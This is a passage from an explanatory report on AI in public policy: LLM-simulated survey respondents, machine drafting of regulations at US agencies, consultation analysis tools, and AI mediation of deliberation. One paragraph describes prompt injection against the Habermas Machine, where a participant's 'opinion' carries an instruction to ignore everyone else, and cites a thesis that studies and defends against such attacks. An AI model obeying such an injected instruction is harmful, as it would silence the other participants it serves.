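Like its closest rival, the AI's winning rule rewarded players according to the share of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. When the tail players were given only 2 coins each, the AI's rule got 47.4 per cent of the vote against that rival, a difference from an even split that could easily be chance.

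Voting lets participants define a good outcome, but the researchers still decide who votes, on which options and by what rule. Here the voters were paid online participants in Britain and the United States, and a simple majority won. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that this risks a tyranny of the majority. In their game the richest player had some protection, because everyone lost when that player stopped contributing. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as disabled passengers who need a costly alteration to every bus, would have no such protection. Koster and colleagues also reject "AI government". They want AI to help develop policies, and elected representatives to keep control of implementing them.

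### Language models as survey respondents

Supporters hope that LLMs can simulate how people would respond to actual policy proposals. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that statistical models extrapolate poorly to new policies, and that older simulations require researchers to write every decision rule by hand. It proposes using LLMs instead of those rules. An analyst might describe a 19-year-old in an outlying town with no car, and ask the model whether she would accept a job 50 minutes away if the bus were free. The analyst would repeat the question for thousands of described people, then change the fare and compare the answers. Researchers have already simulated a universal basic income among more than 10,000 LLM agents, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to assess Canada's national AI strategy.

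The best evidence for testing policies on simulated populations comes from experiments whose results researchers already knew. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 American survey experiments in which randomly chosen groups read different material before answering questions. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would, then compared the simulated groups. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In the version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so exposure to published results cannot explain all of the model's accuracy. The correlations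 were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of experts.

GPT-4 also consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation does not show. If three designs of the bus pass would put 500, 1,000 and 1,500 people into work, and a model predicts 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500, the correlation is perfect. The region could safely use the model to choose the best design, but would wrongly conclude that all three were worth £20 million, because every prediction exceeds the switching value of 2,000 and every true effect falls below it.

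Simulated survey answers can be accurate on average and still be wrong in other ways. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as American survey respondents with specified characteristics, rating their warmth towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the real survey. But the simulated answers varied too little, the statistical relations between people's characteristics and their answers were often wrong, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

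A richer description of each person helps. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The study became known for the finding that the resulting agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since revised it, using Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model of 2026:

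| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic description only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Because people agree on many questions, always guessing the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the scale that produced the well-known 85 per cent figure. Simulating people from demographic descriptions, the cheapest and most common method, scores almost no higher than that.

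The interviews did not help the model predict what people did with money. In five economic games with real stakes, every type of simulation was about as inaccurate as assuming that everyone made the average choice, and the simulated players were more rational than the real ones. Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on both people and simulations. The simulations ranked the effects well but exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9 when given the fullest information and 8.2 when given only demographics. These results matter more for policy than the survey scores, since a free bus pass works by changing what people do when money is at stake.

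### Minorities and policies with no precedent

Supporters often recommend simulated respondents for groups that ordinary surveys reach poorly, but tests in 2025 and 2026 found weaknesses there. The survey firm Verasight (2025) compared its own polling with answers from LLMs given the traits of real respondents. In the results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the average error for the main demographic subgroups was about 8 percentage points, and on disapproval of Donald Trump the error reached 15 points for Black respondents and 30 for Pacific Islanders. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, and a national poll includes so few Pacific Islanders that some of the 30 points may be error in the poll. But academic researchers reached a similar conclusion. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor,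 Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models on policy questions and found them weak on subgroups and highly sensitive to prompt wording.

Park and colleagues report better results. With their richest descriptions and a newer model, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was at most 3.6 points. This is compatible with the other tests, because Park's team measured how often a simulation matched an individual, and had interviewed every individual first. A government that can interview members of a minority for two hours each has less need to simulate them. A government that relies on demographic labels may not notice when the model is wrong about a small group. If the group makes up a tenth of the region's young people and the model misjudges its demand for the pass by 15 points, the error shifts the regional estimate by only 1.5 points.

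There is even less evidence on unprecedented policies, because there is no real outcome to compare with the forecast. Researchers have tested models on new experiments instead. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for entirely unseen studies came 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers. But an unseen study may still involve familiar questions and people in familiar circumstances. A permanent basic income would change those circumstances, including what employers offer and what families plan for. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that LLM agents are less loss-averse than people and discount the future more heavily. Simulated workers with those traits could badly mislead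 a government designing a new pension scheme.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason for such failures. People act on their expectations about policy, so when the policy changes, their behaviour may change too, and relations fitted to the old data may stop holding. Suppose that in past data, unemployment fell when inflation rose. If a government then keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers will come to expect the inflation and demand higher pay, and the fall in unemployment will disappear.

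The same could happen with the bus pass. Analysts might study how young people respond to a three-month fare discount and apply the result to a permanent pass. People are unlikely to move house for a three-month discount, but once the pass is permanent, families may move further out, landlords near bus stops may raise rents, and employers may stop helping with travel costs.

The critique is weaker for small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha's argument that past relations can still be a guide when an intervention is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it. A 5 per cent cut in fares might be modest enough. The argument does not cover radical reforms, which supporters of simulation most want to test because nobody has tried them.

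Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers adapt to each new tax. This is partly right. The workers have no fixed response copied from old data, and they learned to reduce their tax bills by moving income from one year to another, which nobody had programmed. But they can take only the actions the designers gave them, so they cannot hide income, emigrate or vote the planner out. They also pursue a goal the designers chose, which real people may not share.

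Koster and colleagues tested whether that second difference matters. They trained another redistribution rule in the same way, but on virtual players who learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When real people tried both rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on human behaviour. The other rule neglected the head player and paid mainly the other three, so real head players quickly stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. When everyone started with equal coins, the two rules did about equally well. Adaptive agents are therefore a fair substitute for people only in some settings, and only the trial with real people showed which ones.

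Imitating people brings back the Lucas critique, because the recordings come from people living under an earlier rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in which designers need good models of people to find a good policy, but need people living under that policy to build the models. One way out, they suggest, is to design a rule, try it on real people, retrain the model on what they do, and repeat. In one study this took about seven rounds in a simple game, and a country cannot change its tax system that many times to find a good one.

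*LLM Economist* (2025) offers another reply to the critique. Its simulated citizens vote periodically on who sets their taxes, and the paper claims that this mitigates the critique because the rules evolve with the economy. Voting adds a response that the AI Economist lacked, and letting agents adapt removes the assumption that behaviour stays fixed. But the modeller still has to show that the simulated citizens adapt how they work, save and vote as real people would.

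### Validation before a vote

Members of the regional assembly should therefore ask how the simulation performed on a reform whose outcome is known. If a neighbouring region halved its fares two years ago, analysts can fix the model's settings, forecast what happened there and publish the forecast beside the result. If the model is an LLM, the reform must be more recent than its training data, which may otherwise include reports of the result. Park and colleagues' demographic agents looked less impressive when compared with the most common answer, so analysts should also check that the simulation is more accurate than a simple method of this kind.

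Analysts should test a simulation against the outcome it is used to predict. Agreement with an opinion poll supports a forecast of what people will say about the pass, but not of how many will take a job. If the case for the pass depends on creating at least 2,000 jobs, the analysts should report how many jobs the model's past forecasts were off by, separately for each group the policy affects and with enough real respondents in each to make the comparison meaningful. They should also reword the prompts, try another model and, where the simulation ranks policies, change the objective. If giving equality slightly more weight changes the preferred design, the assembly needs to know before it votes.

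Real responses can also correct simulated ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated responses unreliable as a substitute for people and study how to use them as additional measurements within randomised experiments. A survey illustrates the basic idea. Suppose 60 per cent of 10,000 simulated young people would apply for the pass. Researchers also ask 500 real young people, and 45 per cent say they would, while simulations of the same 500 give 57 per cent. The model overstates demand by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 48 per cent. The better the simulations predict individual answers, the more precision the large simulated sample adds to the 500 real answers. Even when it adds little, the real answers still correct the average error.

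If nobody has tried a policy, the assembly cannot use a neighbouring region as a test. Before voting on the full £20 million, it could use simulation to choose two designs out of fifty, pilot both in a few towns, and compare the forecasts with what people did.

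## The case for writing and reviewing regulations by machine

Once the regional assembly has chosen a design for the bus pass, officials have to write it into law. They must define who counts as a resident, decide what proof of age to accept, and make sure the new rules do not contradict older ones on concessionary fares. In the United States, federal agencies do this work through rulemaking, in which an agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments and then issues a legally binding final rule. Writing or revising a complex federal regulation can take months and sometimes years, according to the American investigative news organisation ProPublica. Supporters want to use language models to shorten that time and to help agencies re-examine existing rules.

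Slow rulemaking can lead to deaths that a rule would have prevented. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation proposed devices to stop heavy trucks from speeding, and estimated that they could prevent up to 500 deaths and 10,000 injuries a year, ProPublica reported in a separate investigation. People who want more regulation therefore have as much reason to want faster rulemaking as people who want less.

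Old rules also pile up. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, put the number of federal regulations at about 200,000, according to The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025). One person spending an hour on each would need more than a century of full-time work to read them all.

The case for using software to review regulations predates DOGE. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, notes that agencies often lack the resources to reassess existing rules, a process called retrospective review. It recommends that they consider using algorithmic tools to find rules that are outmoded, redundant or overlapping, and to catch typing errors and wrong cross-references. It also says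 officials should assess the output carefully before relying on it, and tell the public when a tool has influenced a new rule.

The recommendation does not endorse using software to identify which rules an agency should change, strengthen or abolish to serve a law's goals or reduce burdens. In 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States thought the risks and benefits of that use were still unclear. In 2025 DOGE was proposing that use to agencies.

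### From an old rule to a new draft

*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of guides and slides for a DOGE tool, describes the process in detail. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) released the documents under freedom of information law. The slides present the tool as a way to carry out President Trump's executive orders on deregulation. According to DOGE, the president gave agencies 60 days to list regulations to delete, and many missed the deadline. Agencies also had to cut ten rules for every new one, and to save at least as much through deregulation as new rules would cost.

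Suppose a housing rule requires landlords in a federal programme to keep repair records on paper for five years. The software puts each section of the regulations in a spreadsheet row and retrieves the statutes that the section cites as its authority. A language model then compares the section with those statutes. If the statutes require landlords only to keep "adequate records", the model might mark "on paper" and "for five years" for deletion.

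A provision that a statute does not require may still be justified, because legislatures often set a general duty and leave the details to an agency. Five years may be sensible if tenants usually need the records for disputes about old leaks, but a reader could not learn that from the statute alone. The slides list statutory text as the model's legal input and do not mention court decisions or the agency's original reasons for the rule.

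The model also applies nine criteria. One covers rules that merely repeat the statute, which is close to what the Administrative Conference meant by redundancy. Others cover rules whose costs to private parties appear to outweigh their public benefits, or rules that unjustifiably impede innovation. Applying those last criteria requires someone to decide how much a tenant's protection is worth to society.

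Programme officials review the findings, and lawyers may too. The software then drafts the amendments and the preamble, which explains the rule and the reasons for it. It produces both a proposed rule, for changes that might be controversial, and a direct final rule, which is faster and meant for changes unlikely to attract serious objections. The package includes a basic economic impact analysis, and DOGE promised a more complex one within about a month. For the repair records, a useful analysis would estimate what landlords would save on storage and what tenants would lose when evidence disappears, compared with keeping the rule.

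Lawyers edit the drafts and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations. After any public consultation, the software groups the comments by argument. Officials choose which arguments to include, and the model drafts the final rule within minutes.

### The Transportation Department's demonstration

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was planning to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, a family of large language models. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, among other things. More than 100 employees, including senior lawyers and division heads, had attended a demonstration the month before. According to one of them, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations, with staff doing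 the rest.

The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords into Gemini and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains binding federal rules. A similar document for the bus pass would explain at length why young people should travel free but omit the clause granting them free travel.

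Another employee recalled the presenter saying that most of a preamble is "word salad" that Gemini could easily produce. But an agency uses the preamble to set out its evidence and answer objections, and courts expect the reasons given there to support the decision. If officials settle on a rule and then ask a model for reasons, the preamble may read well without explaining why they chose the rule.

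At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, adding, "We want good enough." That standard is reasonable for correcting a cross-reference, but Zerzan did not limit the remark to routine changes. An error in a rule on aircraft maintenance can go unnoticed until there is an accident.

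Several employees objected that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One expected the job to become proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to handing rulemaking to a high-school intern. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought the tools were worth trying, but with a lot of scepticism, because producing a lot of text is not the same as making a good decision.

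One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Neither the department nor Zerzan responded to ProPublica's questions about the plan. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI Strategy*, which predates the demonstration, justifies using AI more generally on the grounds that the scale and speed of the transport system now strain traditional methods of management and oversight. In response to the investigation of its safety rules, a department spokesman also told ProPublica that cutting "duplicative and outdated" regulations lets it concentrate on enforcing the important ones. This is an argument for having fewer rules, regardless of how they are drafted.

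### SweetREX and its claimed savings

DOGE presented its tool at HUD in the summer of 2025 under the name SweetREX, after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year university student. It relied mainly on Gemini, according to a *Wired* report quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*. The slides estimate how many hours lawyers would save on each section of a regulation:

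| Task | Lawyers' hours without the tool | Lawyers' hours with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analysing and answering 100,000 or more comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Drafting the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

The headline saving on the slide is 93 per cent, less than the 96 per cent these rows imply, probably because it also counts the time of policy staff. In the comments row, even the estimate of time without the tool looks wrong. Reading 100,000 comments in 10 hours allows about a third of a second for each. People usually comment on a whole rule rather than one section, but even 10 hours for each of 50 sections would allow only 18 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee quoted in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* called the baseline "wildly incorrect", because analysing comments often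 took weeks even when the department was in a hurry. These numbers look like assumptions rather than measurements, so the true saving could be larger or smaller than DOGE claimed.

HUD's documents repeatedly state that its own policy and legal teams make all the decisions, but they also tell reviewers to treat deletion as the default. An official who agrees with the tool that a section should be deleted just selects "agree". An official who wants to keep a section that the tool recommends deleting should write three or four sentences explaining why it is essential, while deleting a section that the tool recommends keeping needs only about one sentence. Reviewers have several hundred rows to check, so a tired reviewer has an obvious reason to agree with deletions.

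A tool of this kind has been used on real regulations at HUD. A DOGE presentation from July 2025 said the department had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks, or more than 100 each working day, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. Three HUD employees confirmed to the newspaper that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulation, possibly more than 1,000, and suggested edits or deletions. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that one employee said the tool made several errors. The presentation also said the tool had written all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

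DOGE hoped to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, but the White House said in July 2025 that it had not approved any single plan. It is still unknown whether any HUD rule has changed because of SweetREX. The department's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool, and a person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that no one can tell from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* reported that it was still unclear whether HUD had ever used SweetREX. The public therefore lacks the disclosure that the Administrative Conference recommended for much simpler tools.

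### Narrower uses in parliamentary democracies

New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, chose a more limited task. In 2025 it tested a system that writes first drafts of explanatory notes, which describe what each clause of a bill does (Stokel-Walker, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2026). The office linked the test to concerns about over-reliance and about keeping control of its data. Because the clause is already written, a drafter can check the note against it. If the note describes the bus pass as covering everyone under 25 and the clause reads "under 25 and resident for two years", the drafter can see the error.

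Checking laws for mistakes may be even more valuable. In Estonia, an AI tool built by a member of the public flagged a flaw in legislation that was letting online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. Such a tool can be worth using even if it raises many false alarms, as long as people investigate them and don't assume a bill is sound because the tool found nothing.

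In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a broader plan for an office that would use AI to help draft laws and recommend changes to existing ones. The country's federal assembly only advises on legislation, so faster drafting there would face fewer political checks than in New Zealand or Estonia.

### Whether drafting is the bottleneck

How much time machine drafting saves depends on how much of the process consists of drafting. If rulemaking takes T months, drafting accounts for a share d of that time, and software makes drafting k times faster, then:

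new time = T × (1 − d + d/k)

Suppose a rule takes 36 months, including six months of drafting. Software that drafts ten times faster would reduce the total to 30.6 months, and even instantaneous drafting would leave 30. Faster drafting alone could halve the total only if drafting took up at least half of it.

Much of the work of making a rule comes before drafting. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023), which favours using AI in rulemaking, describes an agency first establishing that it needs a rule, then gathering evidence, and only then drafting the text. The center thinks AI could speed up the evidence stage too. It may, but tests of machine-assisted reviews suggest that software is better at finding studies than at working out what conflicting ones show. Zerzan's 30-day target has to cover this stage as well. If the draft takes 20 minutes, the department has the rest of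 the month to do the engineering, the legal research and the cost-benefit analysis, unless it has already done them.

Political opposition can take longer than either stage. The Department of Transportation published its proposal for truck speed limiters in 2016. Many truckers argued that driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic would be dangerous, and many are paid by the mile. The rule stalled for years, the Biden administration revived it in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew it in July 2025. A faster first draft might have saved a few months before 2016, but it would not have settled the nine-year argument that followed.

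The department's pipeline regulator shows how quickly an agency can write rules when its leaders want them. It published 23 proposals under the new administration, mostly to loosen regulation, which is more than it published in all four years under President Biden. ProPublica emphasises the new political leaders, several of whom came from the pipeline industry, and does not mention machine drafting. Rules issued quickly may also have to be withdrawn, as the regulator's rule on reporting accidents was because of a procedural fault.

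Drafting is more likely to be the bottleneck in routine maintenance. An agency needs little new evidence to correct thousands of wrong cross-references and repeal rules for defunct programmes, and few people will object. A model could clear a backlog that overstretched lawyers would otherwise never reach. These are mostly the tasks that the Administrative Conference endorsed in 2023, and the case for machine drafting is much stronger for them than for a new safety standard.

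### Less time to examine each rule

Faster drafting also means more work for the people who have to examine the drafts. According to the HUD slides, output would increase fifteenfold. Suppose a tenants' charity has one lawyer, who can spend 200 hours a year answering proposed rules. If the number of proposals rises from 10 to 150, the time available for each falls from 20 hours to an hour and 20 minutes, even if the agency leaves the consultation period for every rule unchanged. Legislators, journalists and White House reviewers would also have less time for each proposal. Zerzan described the department's approach as "flooding the zone", although he did not say that the aim was to overwhelm critics.

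An agency can reduce scrutiny further by choosing a faster procedure. Under the HUD guide, direct final rules are reserved for changes unlikely to attract significant objections, and policy staff recommend which procedure to use. Staff therefore have to predict how tenants will react before tenants have seen the proposal. If staff wrongly treat the five-year limit on repair records as a technicality, tenants may learn of its repeal with little time to object.

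Some agencies have also lost many of the lawyers who could check machine-drafted rules. By June 2025 HUD's general counsel's office had lost 39 per cent of its staff, including many managing attorneys, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). The Department of Transportation has lost more than 100 lawyers since President Trump returned to office. Supporters can fairly reply that such shortages make automation more useful, but machine drafting works best with experienced lawyers who can spot a plausible mistake. Lawyers reviewing a finished draft have to look for weak points they would have discovered while writing it themselves. Philip Wallach, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Stokel-Walker that errors in machine-assisted drafts are not always obvious and that officials should not sacrifice too much quality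 for speed.

Parliaments can also use machines. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and find overlaps, so that staff can compare them faster than by hand. It also uses AI to flag amendments that may be intended only to obstruct. Similar software could help members of the regional assembly work through 500 amendments to the bus pass bill. They would still need to check the groupings, because an amendment that differs from 40 others by one word may be the only one that excludes part-time students.

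## The case for using machines to hear more of the public

Suppose the regional government publishes its draft rules for the bus pass and receives 10,000 replies. An official who spent two minutes on each would need 333 hours, about nine working weeks, to read them once. According to the British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), sorting written replies by hand can take months and typically uses more than half of a consultation's budget. For larger consultations, analysts sometimes study only a sample.

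The democratic case for machine analysis starts from these limits. The government should consider each resident's reply however many other people write, and software can process every reply. If free text becomes easier to sort, governments can also ask more open questions instead of relying on tick boxes. A young carer could then explain that the proof-of-address rule excludes her, a problem officials might not have thought to list.

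Machine analysis does not make the replies representative, because people choose whether to respond. The Department for Transport therefore warns against treating the share of replies that raise a point as the share of the public that holds it. Even if the region read all 10,000 replies, it would learn nothing about young people who never heard of the consultation.

### How software sorts replies

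Contractors for American agencies used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories, according to Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Software now does similar sorting. It analyses the replies to a question and proposes themes, which for the bus pass might include cost, evening services and fairness to people over 25. Officials merge, rename, add or delete themes. A language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes, and people may check some of the assignments. Officials get a count for each theme and can read the replies assigned to it.

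Some tools also label each reply's stance. Consult, the British government's main tool, first labels each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, according to DSIT's *Consult*, the technology ministry's public record of how the tool works. It later rewrites loaded topics in neutral language, so "a waste of money" and "good value" would both come under "cost", and only the stance label would distinguish them.

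### Consult's agreement with human reviewers

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and its Incubator for AI, an in-house development team, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. In 2025 officials used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government said the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, followed by 22 hours of expert checks, as Stokel-Walker reports. Those 22 hours allow less than two seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all.

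Evaluators measure agreement between Consult and human reviewers with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall work as they do for literature searches, with the reviewer's themes as the standard. If a reviewer finds "cost" and "evening services" in a reply and the software finds only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. An F1 of 1 means complete agreement.

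Three evaluations used live consultations. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) covers a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers one on disability benefits. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the scores for the water review.

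| Consultation | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In the benefits evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Reviewers working alone left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses, while pairs of reviewers gave identical themes for 65 per cent. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process. It also found that Consult was almost equally accurate for disabled respondents and others.

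The comparison between Consult and human reviewers is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own. Suppose two reviewers start from the same labels and each independently changes those on one reply in five. Each reviewer matches Consult on 80 per cent of replies, but they match each other on only about 64 per cent. Consult could therefore match a reviewer better than two reviewers match each other because both started from its labels.

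The Department for Transport tested its own tool, CAT, in two ways. The F1 score was 0.93 when people corrected the tool's labels, but 0.75 when evaluators compared its labels with ones people had assigned independently. The two tests used different questions, so the whole gap may not be due to people seeing the tool's labels in the first test. Where the department could also compare people with each other, CAT generally agreed with them at least as much as they agreed with each other.

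Consult's results varied more on replies from an organised campaign. In the first phase of the benefits evaluation, it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Such a large jump suggests the score depends heavily on who reviews the replies or how officials word the themes.

### The Habermas Machine

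Unlike comment analysis, which sorts what people have already said, machine mediation tries to help them find a position they can share. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then write criticisms of the chosen statement, and the system uses them to revise it. A group discussing the bus pass might start out divided over the cost and end with a statement supporting free travel to work and training, but not at weekends.

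The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views often moved closer together after the exchange. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of British people. A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, so the stronger argument for the system is that it could serve many more groups than human mediators could. But it does not check facts, so a group can agree on a statement that rests on a false estimate of what the pass will cost.

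People can also try to manipulate the mediator. A participant might submit an "opinion" that contains an instruction to ignore everyone else, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulates such attacks using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. It studies how their success depends on the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric, and tests ways to detect and resist them.

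### Augmented democracy

Gudiño-Rosero mainly discusses a more ambitious proposal, augmented democracy, which the researcher César Hidalgo introduced in 2018. In this system, a software agent, or "digital twin", represents a citizen's political preferences. Voters now choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, though they may like one party's transport plans and another's tax plans. Few people have time to study hundreds of separate proposals, but a twin could estimate what the citizen would think of each one.

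The thesis tests whether language models can predict people's political choices, but it doesn't test the form of government. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from a list of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes, making 8,719 choices in all. Gudiño-Rosero trained the models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with traits such as age, education and political orientation, then tested whether the models could predict the other half's choices from their traits.

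The best model chose correctly on 76.7 per cent of pairs, compared with about half for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also did better than assuming that people always prefer their own side's proposals. But all six models predicted left-wing volunteers better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates, so government by twin would represent people unequally from the start. Newer models might make fewer errors, since the thesis used ones from 2024 or earlier.

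The models were more useful for filling gaps in a small sample. The choices of about 13 of the 267 self-selected volunteers, or 5 per cent, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised that to about 75 per cent. This resembles the use of simulated survey respondents alongside real ones. The figures measure popularity among the volunteers, not the Brazilian electorate.

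These tools are at different stages. Governments already use machines to sort comments in live consultations, while researchers have tested machine mediation in experiments. In the Brazilian study, the twins predicted choices that people had already made, and no public decision depended on the predictions.

### Counting opinions and answering reasons

American agencies also use AI to analyse public comments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The US Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

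Labels of this kind help an agency count opinions, but officials running a consultation are also supposed to consider the reasons people give. Suppose 9,000 replies support the bus pass and 999 oppose it. In the one remaining reply, a bus company's lawyer says that an existing contract forbids the region from changing fares before 2028. The letter would account for 0.01 per cent of the replies in a chart of themes, but if the lawyer is right, the region cannot start the scheme before then. If the lawyer also writes that free travel is a good idea, the software might count the letter as support.

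Consult's evaluation offers little reassurance about such letters. To test whether the tool's errors would change the findings of the benefits consultation, the Incubator for AI ranked themes by frequency before and after reviewers' corrections. Themes moved by only half a place on average, but the test excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the responses to a question. If a question received 10,000 responses, a point made in 499 of them would be left out.

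Reviewers also marked 4.5 per cent of responses as raising something outside the list of themes. The Incubator for AI took this as a sign that the list was complete enough, which is fair for common themes. But the lawyer's letter would be in that 4.5 per cent. Consult could not mark a response as fitting none of its themes, so a person had to read the response to find out.

CAT searches for both common themes and rare ones, which the Department for Transport calls "golden insights". In tests without human help, it found about 75 per cent of the themes that people had found. Officials then read a random sample of replies to look for themes it missed. If they read 200 replies out of 10,000, they are almost certain to see a theme that appears in one reply in 20, but have only a 2 per cent chance of seeing the lawyer's letter.

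A summary can lose disagreements as well as rare points. Canada's innovation ministry used four language models to analyse about 64,600 responses to a 2025 consultation on its AI strategy. It reported a success rate of at least 90 per cent in categorising the responses but did not explain how it defined success, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. The ministry also used AI to summarise 32 reports by its expert advisers. Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compares that summary with the reports and argues that it softened blunt advice, such as warnings about slow government procurement, into a list of balanced priorities.

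Geist relied partly on chatbot summaries of his own, and his comparison cannot show whether the software or an official did the softening. He could make the comparison only because the government had published the experts' reports. The government had not published the public's responses, so outsiders could not check that part of the summary in the same way.

Officials could also use a filter to drop comments they dislike. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT to judge whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes that the administration wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American advocacy group, told Government Executive that officials could just as easily have a model ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He was describing a risk, not a known case. People might never find out that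 their comments had been ignored, because the comments could remain on the agency's website.

### Mass and generated comments

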